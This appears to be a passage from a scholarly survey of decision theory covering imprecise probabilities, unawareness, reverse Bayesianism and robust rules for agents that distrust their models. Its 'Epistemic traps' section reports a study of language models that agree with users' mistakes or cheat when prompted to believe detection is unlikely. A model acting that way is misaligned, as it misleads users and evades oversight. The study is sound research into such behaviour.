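Elga considers several repairs. One is for the agent to bet as if its probability were the midpoint of the range, 45%. It should then value a ticket that pays $100 for rain at exactly $45, but evidence too thin to support an exact probability also seems too thin to support an exact price. Another is for the agent's range to narrow to 60–80% when it refuses bet A, so that it then accepts bet B. On that view, someone who decides to wear a rain poncho should become more confident of rain, although choosing clothes provides no evidence about the weather. A third repair requires an agent that refused bet A to accept bet B. Elga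 replies that bet B has the same consequences whether or not bet A came first, so an agent that cares only about money can't be free to refuse it in one case but not the other.

Levi had already accepted the conclusion that Elga finds absurd. Levi held that a rational agent need not use the same distribution from its set for two separate decisions. Elga admits having no further argument against this and asks readers to imagine someone who turns down a guaranteed $5. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that Elga's objection fails if imprecise probabilities are a case of vagueness. One way to develop that idea is that every exact probability in the range favors at least one of the bets, so it could be definite that the agent should take a bet but indefinite which one.

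The maxmin rule has a simpler defense, which Sahlin and Weirich proposed in *Unsharp sharpness* and Elga (2012) accepted in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. Bet A has a worst expected value of −$5 and bet B of −$7.50, so a maxmin agent that considered each offer in isolation would refuse both. But this agent knows that bet B is coming. It can work out that if it accepts bet A, it will want bet B to cover the risk, and will end up with $5 for certain. If it refuses bet A, it will refuse bet B too and end up with nothing, so it takes both.

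Elga notes in the same errata that this rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. Both results occur because the agent looks ahead. It can foresee that bet B will complete a profitable pair, and that the report about the coins will deter it from taking a good bet.

### The edge of the set

How large should the set be? If it contains every prior over a coin's chance of heads, the agent never learns. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, some priors in the set still forecast heads at 1% and others at 99%, because they started out stubborn enough. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. Walley avoided it in 1996 with a model that limits how stubborn the priors may be. In the version for a coin, the forecast for heads after n tosses ranges

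from heads / (n + s) to (heads + s) / (n + s)

where s is a fixed number, often 1 or 2. With s = 2, the forecast could be anything between 0 and 1 before the first toss. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, it lies between 58.8% and 60.8%.

This agent starts out far more modest than one with a single prior, but it also fails on the strictly alternating coin. After 1,000 tosses, the next toss is certain to be heads, yet the agent's probabilities for heads range from 49.9% to 50.1%. Every distribution in its set treats the order of the tosses as irrelevant, so the set converges on the same wrong answer that a single flexible prior reached earlier.

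Formenti observes that the maxmin rule treats all priors in the set alike and excludes all others. Later rules instead penalize priors outside the set according to their distance from it. Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, note that a worst-case evaluation requires someone to specify the set and doesn't by itself determine how the set should change with new information. They derive the set from an ordinary Bayesian posterior over models, so that it shrinks as the posterior concentrates, and deal with misspecification in a separate step.

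The inspector's decision depends almost entirely on which distributions her set includes. Closing is still worth 10 if the kitchen is careless and −20 if it is careful. If her set covers only the two kitchens, five positive strips make closing worth almost 10 even in the worst case, so she closes. If the set also allows a prior of up to 10% for dirty strips, which give no evidence about the kitchen, the worst case for closing is about −5 and she leaves the restaurant open. If the set contains every possible distribution, the worst case for closing is −20 whatever the strips show, so she never closes a restaurant. The second set seems the most sensible of the three, but she can't choose it until she has thought of dirty strips.

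## Unawareness in decision theory, from 1998

The inspector's unawareness of dirty strips is different from thinking them improbable. Someone who gives dirty strips a probability of one in a thousand can name a price for a bet on them and might pay a little to have the strips checked. Someone who has never thought of them would do neither, and asking her about them would end her unawareness. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, describes unawareness as a lack of conception, not a lack of information. Under risk or ambiguity, an agent can conceive of everything relevant and has trouble only with the probabilities.

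*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a man who is having a house built and doesn't foresee that city regulations will rule out the driveway he wants. (The economist Oliver Hart offered this as something he had failed to foresee himself.) The man doesn't know about the problem, but it would be absurd to say that he knows he doesn't know about it. Several economists had already tried to model this kind of unawareness.

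### The impossibility theorem

In the usual model, an event is a set of states, such as all the states in which the strips are dirty. For an event E, let K(E) be the set of states in which the agent knows that E is true, and U(E) the set in which she is unaware of E. The symbol ¬ stands for "not", so ¬K(E) contains every state in which she doesn't know E. Dekel and colleagues leave unawareness undefined and ask only that it meet three conditions:

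*Plausibility*: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E))

*KU introspection*: K(U(E)) = ∅

*AU introspection*: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E))

Plausibility means that if she is unaware of dirty strips, she doesn't know that the strips are dirty and doesn't know that she doesn't know it. KU introspection means that she never knows that she is unaware of dirty strips in particular, though she may well suspect that she has missed something. AU introspection means that if she is unaware of dirty strips, she is also unaware of being unaware of them.

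These seemingly harmless conditions lead to a contradiction. Suppose that in some state she is unaware of E. By AU introspection, she is also unaware of U(E). Plausibility, applied to U(E), then implies that she doesn't know that she doesn't know U(E). But by KU introspection she never knows U(E), so "she doesn't know U(E)" is true in every state. She therefore fails to know something that is true in every state.

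Standard models rule out unawareness. An agent who assigns probabilities gives the set of all states a probability of 1. Imprecise probabilities don't help, because every distribution in a credal set does the same. If the agent always knows whatever is true in all states, she is never unaware of anything.

One could drop that assumption and keep only the weaker one that the agent knows whatever follows from something she knows. But every event implies the set of all states, so an agent who doesn't know this set can't know anything. Dekel and colleagues also tried dropping both assumptions and requiring only that someone who is aware of an event know trivial truths about it, such as "if the strips are dirty, they are dirty". In a standard model, a trivial truth is again the set of all states. An agent who is unaware of something doesn't know this set, so she can't be aware of any event.

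An example with Dr. Watson shows the problem with earlier models. A human intruder would make the dog bark, and a canine intruder would make the cat howl. Neither happens, but Watson misses the significance of the silence and still considers all three possibilities open (man, dog, nobody). He doesn't know that there was a human intruder, and one can calculate that he doesn't know that he doesn't know, which looks like unawareness. But if unawareness means lacking knowledge at every such level, the same calculation implies that Watson is aware that he is unaware of a human intruder.

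Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to these models' use of the same states as both the analyst's and the agent's descriptions of how the world might be. If the agent has never thought of dirty strips, her own states should not specify whether the strips are dirty, but every state in a standard model does.

Not everyone accepts that this rules out standard models. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard models can represent at least two of them. An earlier proposal by Christian Ewerhart also kept a standard model, but its agents believe that any event they are unaware of is false. This fits the inspector's behavior, since she treats the strips as clean, but not the idea that she has no opinion.

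### A lattice of state spaces

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper 2004) separates the two jobs by using many state spaces. In its example, a firm's owner is aware of a possible lawsuit but has never thought of a possible innovation, while a potential buyer is aware only of the innovation. The richest space has four states, each specifying whether there is a lawsuit and whether there is an innovation. Two poorer spaces have two states each. In one, the states specify only whether there is a lawsuit, and in the other, only whether there is an innovation. The poorest space has a single state that specifies neither. The spaces form a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two have a least rich space above them and a richest space below them. Each state has a counterpart in every poorer space, found by deleting whatever that space can't express.

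Six of the nine states can express a lawsuit. The event "there is a lawsuit" contains the three of these in which there is one, and its negation contains the three in which there is none. The remaining three states cannot express a lawsuit, so they belong to neither event. An agent is unaware of the lawsuit when every state it considers possible is one of these last three.

This blocks the proof at its final step. The owner still never knows that he is unaware of the innovation. But the event "he doesn't know that he is unaware of it" is no longer true in all states of the lattice, only in those that can express the innovation. He can fail to know that event and still know everything that is true in all nine states. He also knows whatever follows from what he knows, so all three conditions on unawareness hold without making him ignorant of everything.

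The model also allows a kind of trade that standard theory rules out. In Schipper's example, a share in the firm is worth $100, the lawsuit would lower that by $20, and the innovation would raise it by $20. The owner is happy to sell at $100 because they think the share is worth $100 or $80, while the buyer is happy to pay that because they think it is worth $100 or $120. Ordinarily each would take the other's eagerness as a bad sign, but here each believes the other has thought of neither possibility, so neither infers anything from it.

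However, whoever drew the lattice knew about both the lawsuit and the innovation. The owner's model consists of the two spaces without the innovation, and nothing in them indicates that a richer space exists. The lattice represents unawareness very well from the outside, but it gives the unaware agent no reason to doubt its model.

Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin (2026), in *Do You Know What I Mean?*, start from two agents with separate languages and ask when one can translate the other's statements, without assuming an all-knowing outsider. Suppose one agent describes oil prices in steps of $10 and the other in steps of 100 yuan, or $15. "Between 500 and 700 yuan" means $75 to $105, which the first agent can only bracket between the narrower "$80 to $100" and the wider "$70 to $110". It therefore has a range of probabilities for the statement, as in imprecise probability. If the other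 agent also allows for negative prices, which the first has never considered, then the first agent has no statement wide enough to cover "below 200 yuan". Guerdjikova and colleagues prove that the two languages fit into one joint state space exactly when a translation that meets their axioms exists.

### Reverse Bayesianism

What should the owner believe once he does learn of the innovation? Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that the old states keep their relative probabilities. If π₀ is the agent's distribution before the discovery and π₁ the one after it, then for any two old states s and s′

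π₁(s) / π₁(s′) = π₀(s) / π₀(s′)

Ordinary conditionalization removes states and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Reverse Bayesianism gets its name because it adds new states and scales down the probabilities of the old ones in proportion. Wenmackers and Romeijn's open-minded Bayesianism follows the same rule.

Suppose an agent gives two states probabilities of 60% and 40%, then discovers a third and gives it 20%. The rule keeps the old states in their old ratio, so they split the remaining 80% into 48% and 32%. The rule doesn't determine the new state's probability. The agent could also have given it 10%, leaving 54% and 36% for the old states, or 50%, leaving 30% and 20%.

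The gap arises because Karni and Vierø derive probabilities from the agent's choices between acts. Their axioms link its choices before and after the discovery. One axiom requires the agent to rank lotteries with known odds the same way both times. We can infer the ratio of 60 to 40 from the agent's earlier bets, but not the 20, because the agent never bet on a state it hadn't thought of.

A single discovery can also leave the probabilities of several new states undetermined. In this framework, a state specifies the result of every available act. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a drug company that can fund either of two research programs. Each program would either yield a treatment for one condition or fail, so there are four states. When the company realizes that either program might instead yield a treatment for some other condition, there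 are nine states, and it has to find probabilities for the five new ones.

### Do the ratios have to stay fixed?

The philosopher Anna Mahtani raised a problem for the rule in 2021. In her example, you are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give Bob and the landlord 50% each. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant, and you give this person 20%. If the ratio between Bob and the landlord stays fixed, each gets 40%. But you also gave "a tenant is singing" and "the landlord is singing" 50% each, and that ratio has moved to 60–40. To keep it fixed, you would have to leave the landlord at 50% and cut Bob to 30%. Before the discovery, "Bob" and "a tenant" picked out the same state, so nothing in your old beliefs determines which ratio to keep.

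This can change the inspector's decision. After five positive strips, her odds are 3.2 million to one that the kitchen is careless. Then she thinks of dirty strips, which would turn positive in either kind of kitchen. If she keeps her odds between careless and careful fixed, she closes the restaurant. If she goes back to her even prior, sets aside 1% for dirty strips, and applies Bayes' theorem to the five results again, the odds fall to about 1.03 to one. The rule works here if she applies it to her prior rather than to her current beliefs, but then she has to remember her evidence and update on it again.

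Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in 2021 that the ratios between the probabilities of old possibilities can rightly shift even when there is no old data to rework. In one of their cases, someone wonders whether the local cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy, then realizes that the difficulty of the film's language matters too. She thinks the owner is simple-minded, so she expects a film with easy language. She associates easy language with thrillers, so a thriller becomes more likely relative to a comedy. The new distinction has made some of her old knowledge relevant. This seems a convincing objection to requiring fixed ratios in general. Fixed ratios look more like a sensible default for discoveries that don't affect how the old possibilities compare.

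Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) loosened the theory by allowing a discovery to rule out states the agent had previously thought possible.

### Laboratory tests

Becker and colleagues tested whether people keep the ratios fixed. In their first experiment, 344 participants in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched 20 draws from an urn holding 24 balls marked with a prize of 80 tokens and 36 marked 190. The participants didn't know how many balls of each kind there were. They estimated the probability of each prize and were paid in a way that rewarded honest answers. The experimenters then showed them a second urn containing a new prize, either 15 tokens or 375, and emptied it into the first. The second urn held 15 balls, so the true proportions went from 40 and 60% to 32, 48 and 20%. The participants then gave new estimates, again having to guess the new prize's share.

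Some participants were told at the start that the urn held exactly two prizes, and others that new ones might be added at any point. There were also two possible new prizes, which made four versions of the experiment. The ratio between the old prizes changed significantly only in the version with a warning and a high new prize, and the average change there was tiny.

Most participants changed their ratio, which these averages don't show. Of the 343 people in this comparison, 153 raised it and 122 lowered it, mostly by small amounts, and 68 kept it exactly the same. So people did not follow the rule exactly, but apart from the one version, they showed no clear tendency to depart from it in either direction.

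In the second experiment, 174 participants at Warwick each drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns. After every draw, they revised their estimates, including one for colors they hadn't seen yet. The researchers had planned for 300 participants, but the pandemic prevented this. They made nine comparisons of the ratios between estimates for old colors before and after a new color appeared, and found no significant changes after correcting for multiple tests. The ratio stayed exactly constant in about 43% of cases. But in nearly two thirds of those, the participants had left their estimates for the old colors unchanged, which a button on the screen made easy.

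In both experiments, fixed ratios were also the right answer, because adding red marbles to an urn can't change the proportion of black to white. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, includes situations in which the old possibilities may have been replaced altogether. In those situations, participants eventually gave up their old view and adopted a completely different one. This suggests that people keep the ratios when they have reason to think the old possibilities are still in place, which is roughly what the critics recommend.

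### Knowing that something is missing

An agent that has been surprised before might expect to be surprised again. Karni and Vierø extended their theory in 2017 to cover this *awareness of unawareness*. They add a consequence to the agent's list, "none of the above", which stands for anything the agent can't describe. The drug company then has nine states even before its discovery, and five of them involve the unknown result. The agent assigns probabilities to these states and a utility to the unknown result. When it discovers something new, the probability of further surprises can rise or fall, because the discovery may mean that there is less left to find or that the agent had been overlooking a lot.

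This is the earlier catch-all with a utility as well as a probability, and the utility can determine what the agent does. Suppose a company is choosing between two programs, and a successful treatment is worth 100 and failure 0. The first program has a 30% chance of success. The second has a 25% chance of success and a 20% chance of producing something nobody can describe. The company should prefer the second program if it values the indescribable result at more than 25. The theory shows how an outsider could infer this value from the company's choices, but it doesn't help a company that is still deciding what to choose.

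People may assign little probability to surprises. In the first of Becker and colleagues' experiments, 193 participants were warned that new prizes might be added, but only six left any probability for a prize they hadn't seen. After the surprise, 27 did. Participants in the second experiment were asked directly about unseen colors, and about a third still expected one after the last draw.

### Switching paradigms

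In 2012 the economist Pietro Ortoleva proposed another way to prepare for surprises, which is to keep alternative priors in reserve. The agent in his model gives each prior a weight but acts only on the one with the highest weight. If an observation has a probability above a threshold ε under the prior in use, the agent updates that prior by Bayes' rule. Otherwise it multiplies the weight of each prior by the probability that prior gave to the observation, adopts the prior with the highest product, and updates it on the observation.

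Suppose the inspector's threshold is one in a thousand. Her usual prior, which assumes clean strips, has a weight of 95%, and another, which assumes dirty strips, has 5%. Five positives have a probability of 0.00016 under the usual prior, below the threshold, so she reconsiders. She multiplies each prior's weight by the probability it gives to five positives. The results are about 0.00015 for clean strips and 0.05 for dirty ones, so she switches to the dirty-strip prior. Unlike conditionalization, this rule depends on how improbable the results were.

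The threshold is a matter of choice, and even an ordinary record has a probability below it if the record is long enough. That isn't a problem by itself, because an agent that reconsiders may well pick the same prior again. The more serious limitation is that the inspector can switch only to a prior she already has, so Ortoleva's model doesn't cover a possibility that had never occurred to her.

### Causal models that fail

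In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) apply these ideas to an agent that acts on the world and learns from the results. The agent is unsure how causes and effects are connected, so it assigns probabilities to different *causal models*, which are sets of equations that compute the value of each variable from the others. It also works out what would happen if it set a variable itself.

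Their leading example is a story from colonial India about a governor who pays a bounty for dead cobras. In his model, the bounty leads people to hunt cobras, and the population falls. In fact, people also start to breed cobras for the money, many escape, and the population grows. He expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but he gets −5.

The result has zero probability under the only model the governor believes, so Bayes' rule would require him to divide zero by zero. Halpern and colleagues therefore give the agent a *conditional probability system*, which specifies its beliefs for every possible body of evidence, including evidence it considers impossible. When the models it believes can't explain what it sees, it switches to the beliefs specified for that evidence, which give probability to models that can. The governor then accepts that people breed snakes and withdraws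 the bounty. Halpern and colleagues interpret these beliefs about seemingly impossible evidence as the analyst's description of how the agent will react, not as something the agent has in mind. Their model therefore specifies that the governor comes to think of breeding, but not how he comes to think of it.

He was lucky, in a way, that his mistake led to an act that exposed it. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe that prays before every sunrise because it believes the sun won't rise otherwise. The sun always rises, as predicted. They call this a *steady state*, a combination of beliefs and an act in which the act is best given the beliefs and its results never change them. Skipping a single prayer would refute the tribe's theory, but the tribe never skips one because it believes that doing so would stop the sun from rising.

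If chance plays no part in the environment and the reserve beliefs cover the true model, the agent always reaches a steady state, because each change of mind eliminates at least one of a finite number of models. That state may still be a false one, like the tribe's. When chance does play a part, the agent may never settle. Suppose it can press a left or a right button and considers only two models. In one, the right button wins 75% of the time and the left 50%. In the other, the rates are swapped. In truth, both buttons win 50% of the time. While the agent presses the right button, the results match the model that favors the left. Ten wins and ten losses are enough to bring odds of 18 to 1 in favor of the right button back to about even. The agent then switches to the left button, where the same thing happens. It alternates forever and never reconsiders its models, because it never sees anything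 they rule out.

Could the tribe reason its way out by admitting that its model may be incomplete? Halpern and colleagues define the value of an act a for such an agent as

ξ(a) · v* + (1 − ξ(a)) · (ordinary expected value of a)

Here ξ(a) is the agent's probability that the act will lead to something none of its current models can explain. The agent revises this probability with experience. The other new term, v*, is its best guess at how well things would go from then on if that happened and it had to abandon its current beliefs. The ordinary expected value comes from the agent's current models and includes the value for later choices of what it may learn.

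Suppose a sunrise is worth 10 to the tribe, a prayer is worth −1, and each day counts 90% as much as the day before. Praying forever is worth 90. Skipping one day and then resuming is worth 81 by the tribe's model. If the tribe learned that the sun rises anyway, it could stop praying, which would be worth 100. But even a tribe that correctly set v* at 100 would skip a prayer only if it thought a surprise at least 47% likely. If it thought a surprise 5% likely, it would skip only if v* exceeded 261. Halpern and colleagues note that the agent finds the unknown attractive only when it expects little from the acts it understands, and the tribe expects quite a lot from praying.

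They give no method for choosing v*. Becker and colleagues found that participants who had heard that new prizes might appear asked for 22–25% more to sell a draw from the original urn, which hints that people are hopeful about the unknown. They caution that people often ask for more when they sell something uncertain. A more pessimistic tribe might imagine that an unforeseen event would be worse than losing the sun for a day. It would then set v* below 81, and the more likely it thought a surprise was, the more reason it would have to keep praying.

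## Decision rules for agents that distrust their models, from 2001

The tribe that prays for the sunrise never sees evidence against its theory, because it never skips a prayer. In 2016 the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo gave a general definition of this kind of situation. Their agent is wrong without suspecting it, which the decision rules in this section try to prevent.

An act is a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if it has the highest expected utility under some belief that gives probability only to the hypotheses nearest the truth. These are the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, measured on the data that the act itself produces. Berk's theorem explains why a Bayesian agent's beliefs end up on the nearest hypotheses. In this equilibrium, unlike in Berk's theorem, the nearest hypotheses depend on what the agent does.

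*Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) retells one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, about a worker who misunderstands progressive taxes. Suppose the average tax rate rises by half a percentage point for every $1,000 earned, so that an income of $50,000 is taxed at 25% and one of $100,000 at 50%. The worker believes that the rate is the same at every income and that they only have to learn what it is. For the worker, the effort of earning one more dollar is as bad as losing 1 cent for every $1,000 already earned.

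The best income is $50,000, where the next dollar takes 50 cents' worth of effort and is taxed 50 cents. The worker instead earns about $66,700. The tax bill there is a third of income, so the worker expects to keep 67 cents of the next dollar, just enough to make up for the effort of earning it. The tax on that dollar is actually 67 cents. Because the worker never sees a bill for any other income, every year's bill is consistent with the belief that the tax is a flat one third.

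### Epistemic traps

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply the same definition to AI systems. Their first model is about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. An agent can agree with a user's mistake or correct it, and then receives approval or doesn't. Agreement really wins approval with probability p_S and honesty with probability p_H. But the agent puts the two on a single scale. If agreement wins approval with probability θ, it assumes that honesty wins it with probability 1 − θ, so it can't represent a user who likes both. When a share π of its answers agree with the user, the nearest value is

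θ = π · p_S + (1 − π) · (1 − p_H)

Suppose agreement wins approval 60% of the time and honesty 80%. An agent that always agrees concludes that θ is 0.6, infers that honesty would succeed only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. An agent that is always honest concludes that θ is 0.2 and stays honest. Both behaviors are equilibria, although honesty is better. If both rates are below one half, neither is an equilibrium, because trying either one makes the other look better. Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only behavior that can persist exactly when p_H is above one half and p_S is below it. For an agent with a correct model, p_H would only need to exceed p_S.

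A second theorem covers an agent that can cheat. With the payoffs used in the experiments, cheating earns 100 if it works and loses 100 if it is detected, while honesty earns 10. Cheating therefore has the higher expected payoff only if the risk of detection is below 45%. Suppose the true risk is above 45%, but the agent can only believe in risks within a fixed range. If the whole range is below 45%, the agent cheats forever, since no number of failures can push its belief past the top of the range. If the whole range is above 45%, it is always honest.

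If the range includes values on both sides, honesty is an equilibrium and cheating is not. Xu and colleagues still count cheating as "rationalizable", because an agent that has been honest has no evidence about the risk and might be optimistic. This is weaker than it sounds, because an optimistic Bayesian agent that kept cheating and remembered all its results would learn that the risk was too high and stop for good.

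Besides proving theorems, Xu and colleagues ran experiments in which language models from six families made 50 choices in a row, with the ten most recent results in the prompt. In the sycophancy game, the models almost never agreed with the user's mistake when p_H was above one half and p_S below it. Their behavior varied a lot between runs when both were above one half, and they switched most often when both were below. The theory predicts this pattern, but a simple habit of repeating whatever just won approval and switching after a failure would also produce it. So the results don't establish that the models put agreement and honesty on a single scale.

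In the cheating game, the researchers set the range of beliefs through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. Models prompted to believe that the risk of detection was at most 10% cheated nearly every time, even when detection was almost certain. Those prompted to believe that it was at least 90% almost never cheated, even when there was no risk. These results match the theorem's predictions. But the theorem assumes that beliefs outside the range are impossible, and a prompt doesn't make them impossible, so the models may just have followed instructions.

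Xu and colleagues conclude that safety depends on an agent's built-in beliefs and that designers should shape those beliefs so that unsafe acts never look worthwhile. That is right for the agent in the cheating theorem. However, a fixed pessimistic belief can be as false as a fixed optimistic one, the designer has to know in advance which errors are harmless, and the agent still has no doubts about its model.

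### The multiplier rule

In 2001 the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a rule for an agent that has one model and doesn't quite trust it. They adapted it from control theory, where engineers design systems that must still work when the equations are slightly off. The agent evaluates an act with utility u by

V = min over p of { E_p[u] + λ · D(p ‖ q) }

Here q is the *reference model*, the agent's best guess, and p can be any other distribution. The agent imagines an opponent who picks p to make the act go badly but faces a penalty for moving away from q. The penalty is the relative entropy D(p ‖ q), also called the KL divergence, times a positive number λ. A high λ penalizes alternatives heavily, so it represents trust in q.

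It looks as though the agent would have to search through every possible distribution. Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, gives a short proof that it doesn't. Let Z = E_q[exp(−u/λ)], and define a distribution p* that shifts probability toward bad outcomes:

p*(x) = q(x) · exp(−u(x)/λ) / Z

Taking logs and rearranging gives u = −λ log Z − λ log(p*/q). If we substitute this for u in the expression in braces, the terms in q cancel and leave

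E_p[u] + λ · D(p ‖ q) = −λ log Z + λ · D(p ‖ p*)

Only the last term depends on p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals p*. The minimum is therefore

V = −λ log E_q[exp(−u/λ)]

and p* is the distribution the agent acts as if it believed.

Take an act that pays +10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Its expected utility is 8. With λ = 10, Z is 0.9 · e⁻¹ + 0.1 · e, or 0.603, so the act is worth −10 · log 0.603, or 5.06. The loss has a share of 0.272/0.603 in p*, so the agent treats it as 45% likely. Other values of λ give very different answers:

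| λ | Value of the act | Probability of the loss under p* |
|---|---|---|
| No distrust (λ infinite) | 8.00 | 10% |
| 100 | 7.81 | 12% |
| 10 | 5.06 | 45% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 86% |
| 1 | −7.70 | over 99.99% |

The agent's p* depends on the act it is evaluating, so the 45% isn't its actual belief about the chance of the loss. For the opposite bet, it would exaggerate the chance of the other outcome. An observer may also struggle to identify the agent's distrust, because the same closed form describes an agent that trusts q completely but is more averse to risk. To tell the two apart, the observer must compare the agent's choices under q with its choices at known odds.

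λ is measured in units of utility, so the size of the stakes matters. If we double the payoffs to +20 and −20 and keep λ at 10, the act's value falls from 5.06 to 1.50. The agent would then rather have a sure 2. But if it is offered a coin flip between the doubled act and nothing, or a coin flip between the sure 2 and nothing, it prefers the first. The flips halve the stakes, so the comparison is now between 5.06 and 1.

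A maxmin agent never reverses itself like this, because Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms forbid it. In 2006 Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini axiomatized a wider family that allows it, called *variational preferences*:

V = min over p of { E_p[u] + c(p) }

The function c assigns a penalty to each distribution. Formenti notes that both earlier rules are special cases. The multiplier rule sets c to λ times the relative entropy, and the maxmin rule sets c to zero inside the credal set and infinity outside it.

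### Several models, none of them trusted

An agent often has several models and thinks that all of them are simplifications. A government choosing a climate policy, for example, may have a handful of climate models that disagree. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call these *structured models*, meaning that the agent has substantive reasons for proposing them. All other distributions are *unstructured*. Nobody believes in any of these in particular, and they serve only to test how an act would do if the structured models were wrong. With Q as the set of structured models, the value of an act is

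V = min over p of { E_p[u] + min over q in Q of c(p, q) }

where c(p, q) is a distance that is zero only when p and q are the same. The penalty on p is thus its distance from the nearest structured model.

When the distance is λ times the relative entropy, the agent can apply the multiplier rule to each structured model and take the lowest result. Suppose the loss in the earlier bet has a probability of 10% under one model and 20% under another. With λ = 10, the bet is worth 5.06 under the first and 1.77 under the second, so the agent values it at 1.77.

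The axioms involve two rankings of acts. One is the agent's considered judgment, which may leave some pairs of acts unranked. The other determines its choices and must be complete, because the agent has to choose something. Two axioms link them. If the agent judges one act at least as good as another, it must also rank them that way when choosing. If it can't judge an uncertain act at least as good as a sure outcome, it takes the sure outcome. In the example, the agent can't rank the bet against a sure 3, because the bet is better under one model and worse under the other, so it takes the 3.

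Further axioms tie the agent's judgments to the structured models. The agent judges one act better than another if the first is better under each structured model taken separately, and dropping a model from the set can't overturn a judgment. If every structured model implies that two acts certainly have the same result, the agent is indifferent between them. Another axiom lets only the structured models and their mixtures count against an act without a penalty. Together with some technical conditions, these axioms hold if and only if the agent follows the formula above for some utility and some distance. The agent has to specify the set Q in advance, because the axioms don't produce it. In Savage's theory, by contrast, the agent's choices reveal its probabilities.

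If the penalty is infinite for everything outside Q, the agent considers only its structured models and follows the maxmin rule. In the example, it values the bet at 6, the lower of 8 and 6. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that the multiplier version approaches this value as λ grows. They therefore classify the maxmin agent as neutral toward misspecification. The agent acts as if one of its models must be right, even though it is very cautious about which one.

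An agent with a prior over its structured models can average over them instead of taking the worst one. Hashidate studies a version with two penalties, one for doubting each model and one for doubting the prior weights. The rule reduces to the multiplier rule applied to the agent's Bayesian mixture if and only if the two penalties are equal. With weights of one half on each model and λ = 10 for both penalties, the bet is worth 3.28. An agent that distrusts its models and its weights to different degrees can't get the right answer by applying one penalty to the mixture, even though the mixture is all a standard Bayesian needs for prediction.

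### Distrust that depends on the evidence

It seems odd for an agent to distrust a model equally whether it has predicted well or badly. Lanzani's agent adjusts. It updates the weights on its models by Bayes' rule and averages their multiplier values, but it also recalculates λ as it goes. After t observations,

1/λ = (log-likelihood shortfall) / (c · t)

The shortfall is the difference in log-likelihood between the best distribution in a much wider set and the best of the agent's own models. The constant c controls how readily the agent distrusts its models, and a smaller c makes it distrust them more. (Lanzani's λ is the reciprocal of the λ used here.) If one of the models is right, the average shortfall and the distrust both go to zero. If all are wrong, the average shortfall approaches the KL divergence of the nearest model from the true distribution.

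Lanzani's simplest example is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. An agent can bet 1 on heads, bet 1 on tails, or stay out, and it considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 90% or that it is 40%. The 40% hypothesis is closer to the true chance in KL divergence, so a standard Bayesian agent becomes certain of it and bets on tails, losing 0.2 per toss on average when it could have stayed out.

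Whether Lanzani's agent bets depends on c. The nearest hypothesis has a divergence of 0.081, so λ settles at c/0.081. Under that hypothesis, a bet on tails wins with probability 0.6, but the multiplier rule gives the bet a negative value once λ is below about 2.47. The agent therefore declines to bet if c is less than 0.2, and otherwise keeps betting and losing.

Lanzani proves that for each decision problem of a certain type, some c makes the agent both safe and consistent. The agent is safe if its long-run average payoff never falls more than slightly below what it could guarantee itself whatever happened. It is consistent if it earns almost as much as the best act would whenever one of its models is close enough to the truth. In some problems, an agent cannot be both if its distrust always grows much faster or much more slowly than the average shortfall. The result requires the same model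 to be nearest to the truth whatever the agent does. This excludes many problems in which an agent learns about an option only by trying it, such as choosing between slot machines.

How fast distrust grows also determines where a misspecified agent can settle. If the agent is too lenient toward its models, it ends in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, as if it had no doubts. If it is too demanding, it ends up preparing for the worst outcome its models allow. With the rule above, the act it settles on is best under the multiplier rule, with a λ that reflects how badly its nearest model fits. The agent may also never settle. Lanzani describes a central bank whose models predict well under a cautious policy. As its distrust fades, the bank tries a more aggressive policy, but then the models start to fail and it returns to the cautious one.

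Distrust can help the taxpayer too. A taxpayer who suspects the model is wrong sees a larger income as a larger gamble on it, and so aims for a lower income, which is closer to the best one. This happens only if the model fits badly at the income the taxpayer actually chooses. If tax bills vary from year to year by as much as the taxpayer expects, the flat rate fits perfectly and gives no reason for suspicion. Lanzani also finds that distrust makes some mistakes worse, in particular the neglect of correlations.

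Lanzani compares this approach to Savage's small worlds, because the agent uses Bayes' rule inside a simplified model while testing how well the simplification fits. Like any model check, the test can detect only some kinds of error. Lanzani assumes that outcomes are independent over time for any given act, and even the wider set contains only distributions of that kind. A model that gives the strictly alternating coin a 50% chance of heads on every toss would therefore pass, because no distribution with independent tosses fits the record better, and the agent would trust that model more and more.

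Formenti extends the idea to games in which players learn only part of what the others do. In a *self-confirming equilibrium under model misspecification*, each player has a set of structured beliefs that the feedback can't refute, and acts on them with a penalty for departures, as in Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' rule. Better feedback leaves fewer such equilibria. More surprisingly, distrust makes some ordinary Nash equilibria disappear. Players who randomize in a Nash equilibrium are indifferent between several acts. Suppose one act pays +10 or −10 with equal chances and another pays 0 for sure. Both have an expected utility of 0, but with λ = 10 the risky one is worth −4.34, so a distrustful player abandons it even if its beliefs about the others are correct.

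### Setting λ, and events with probability zero

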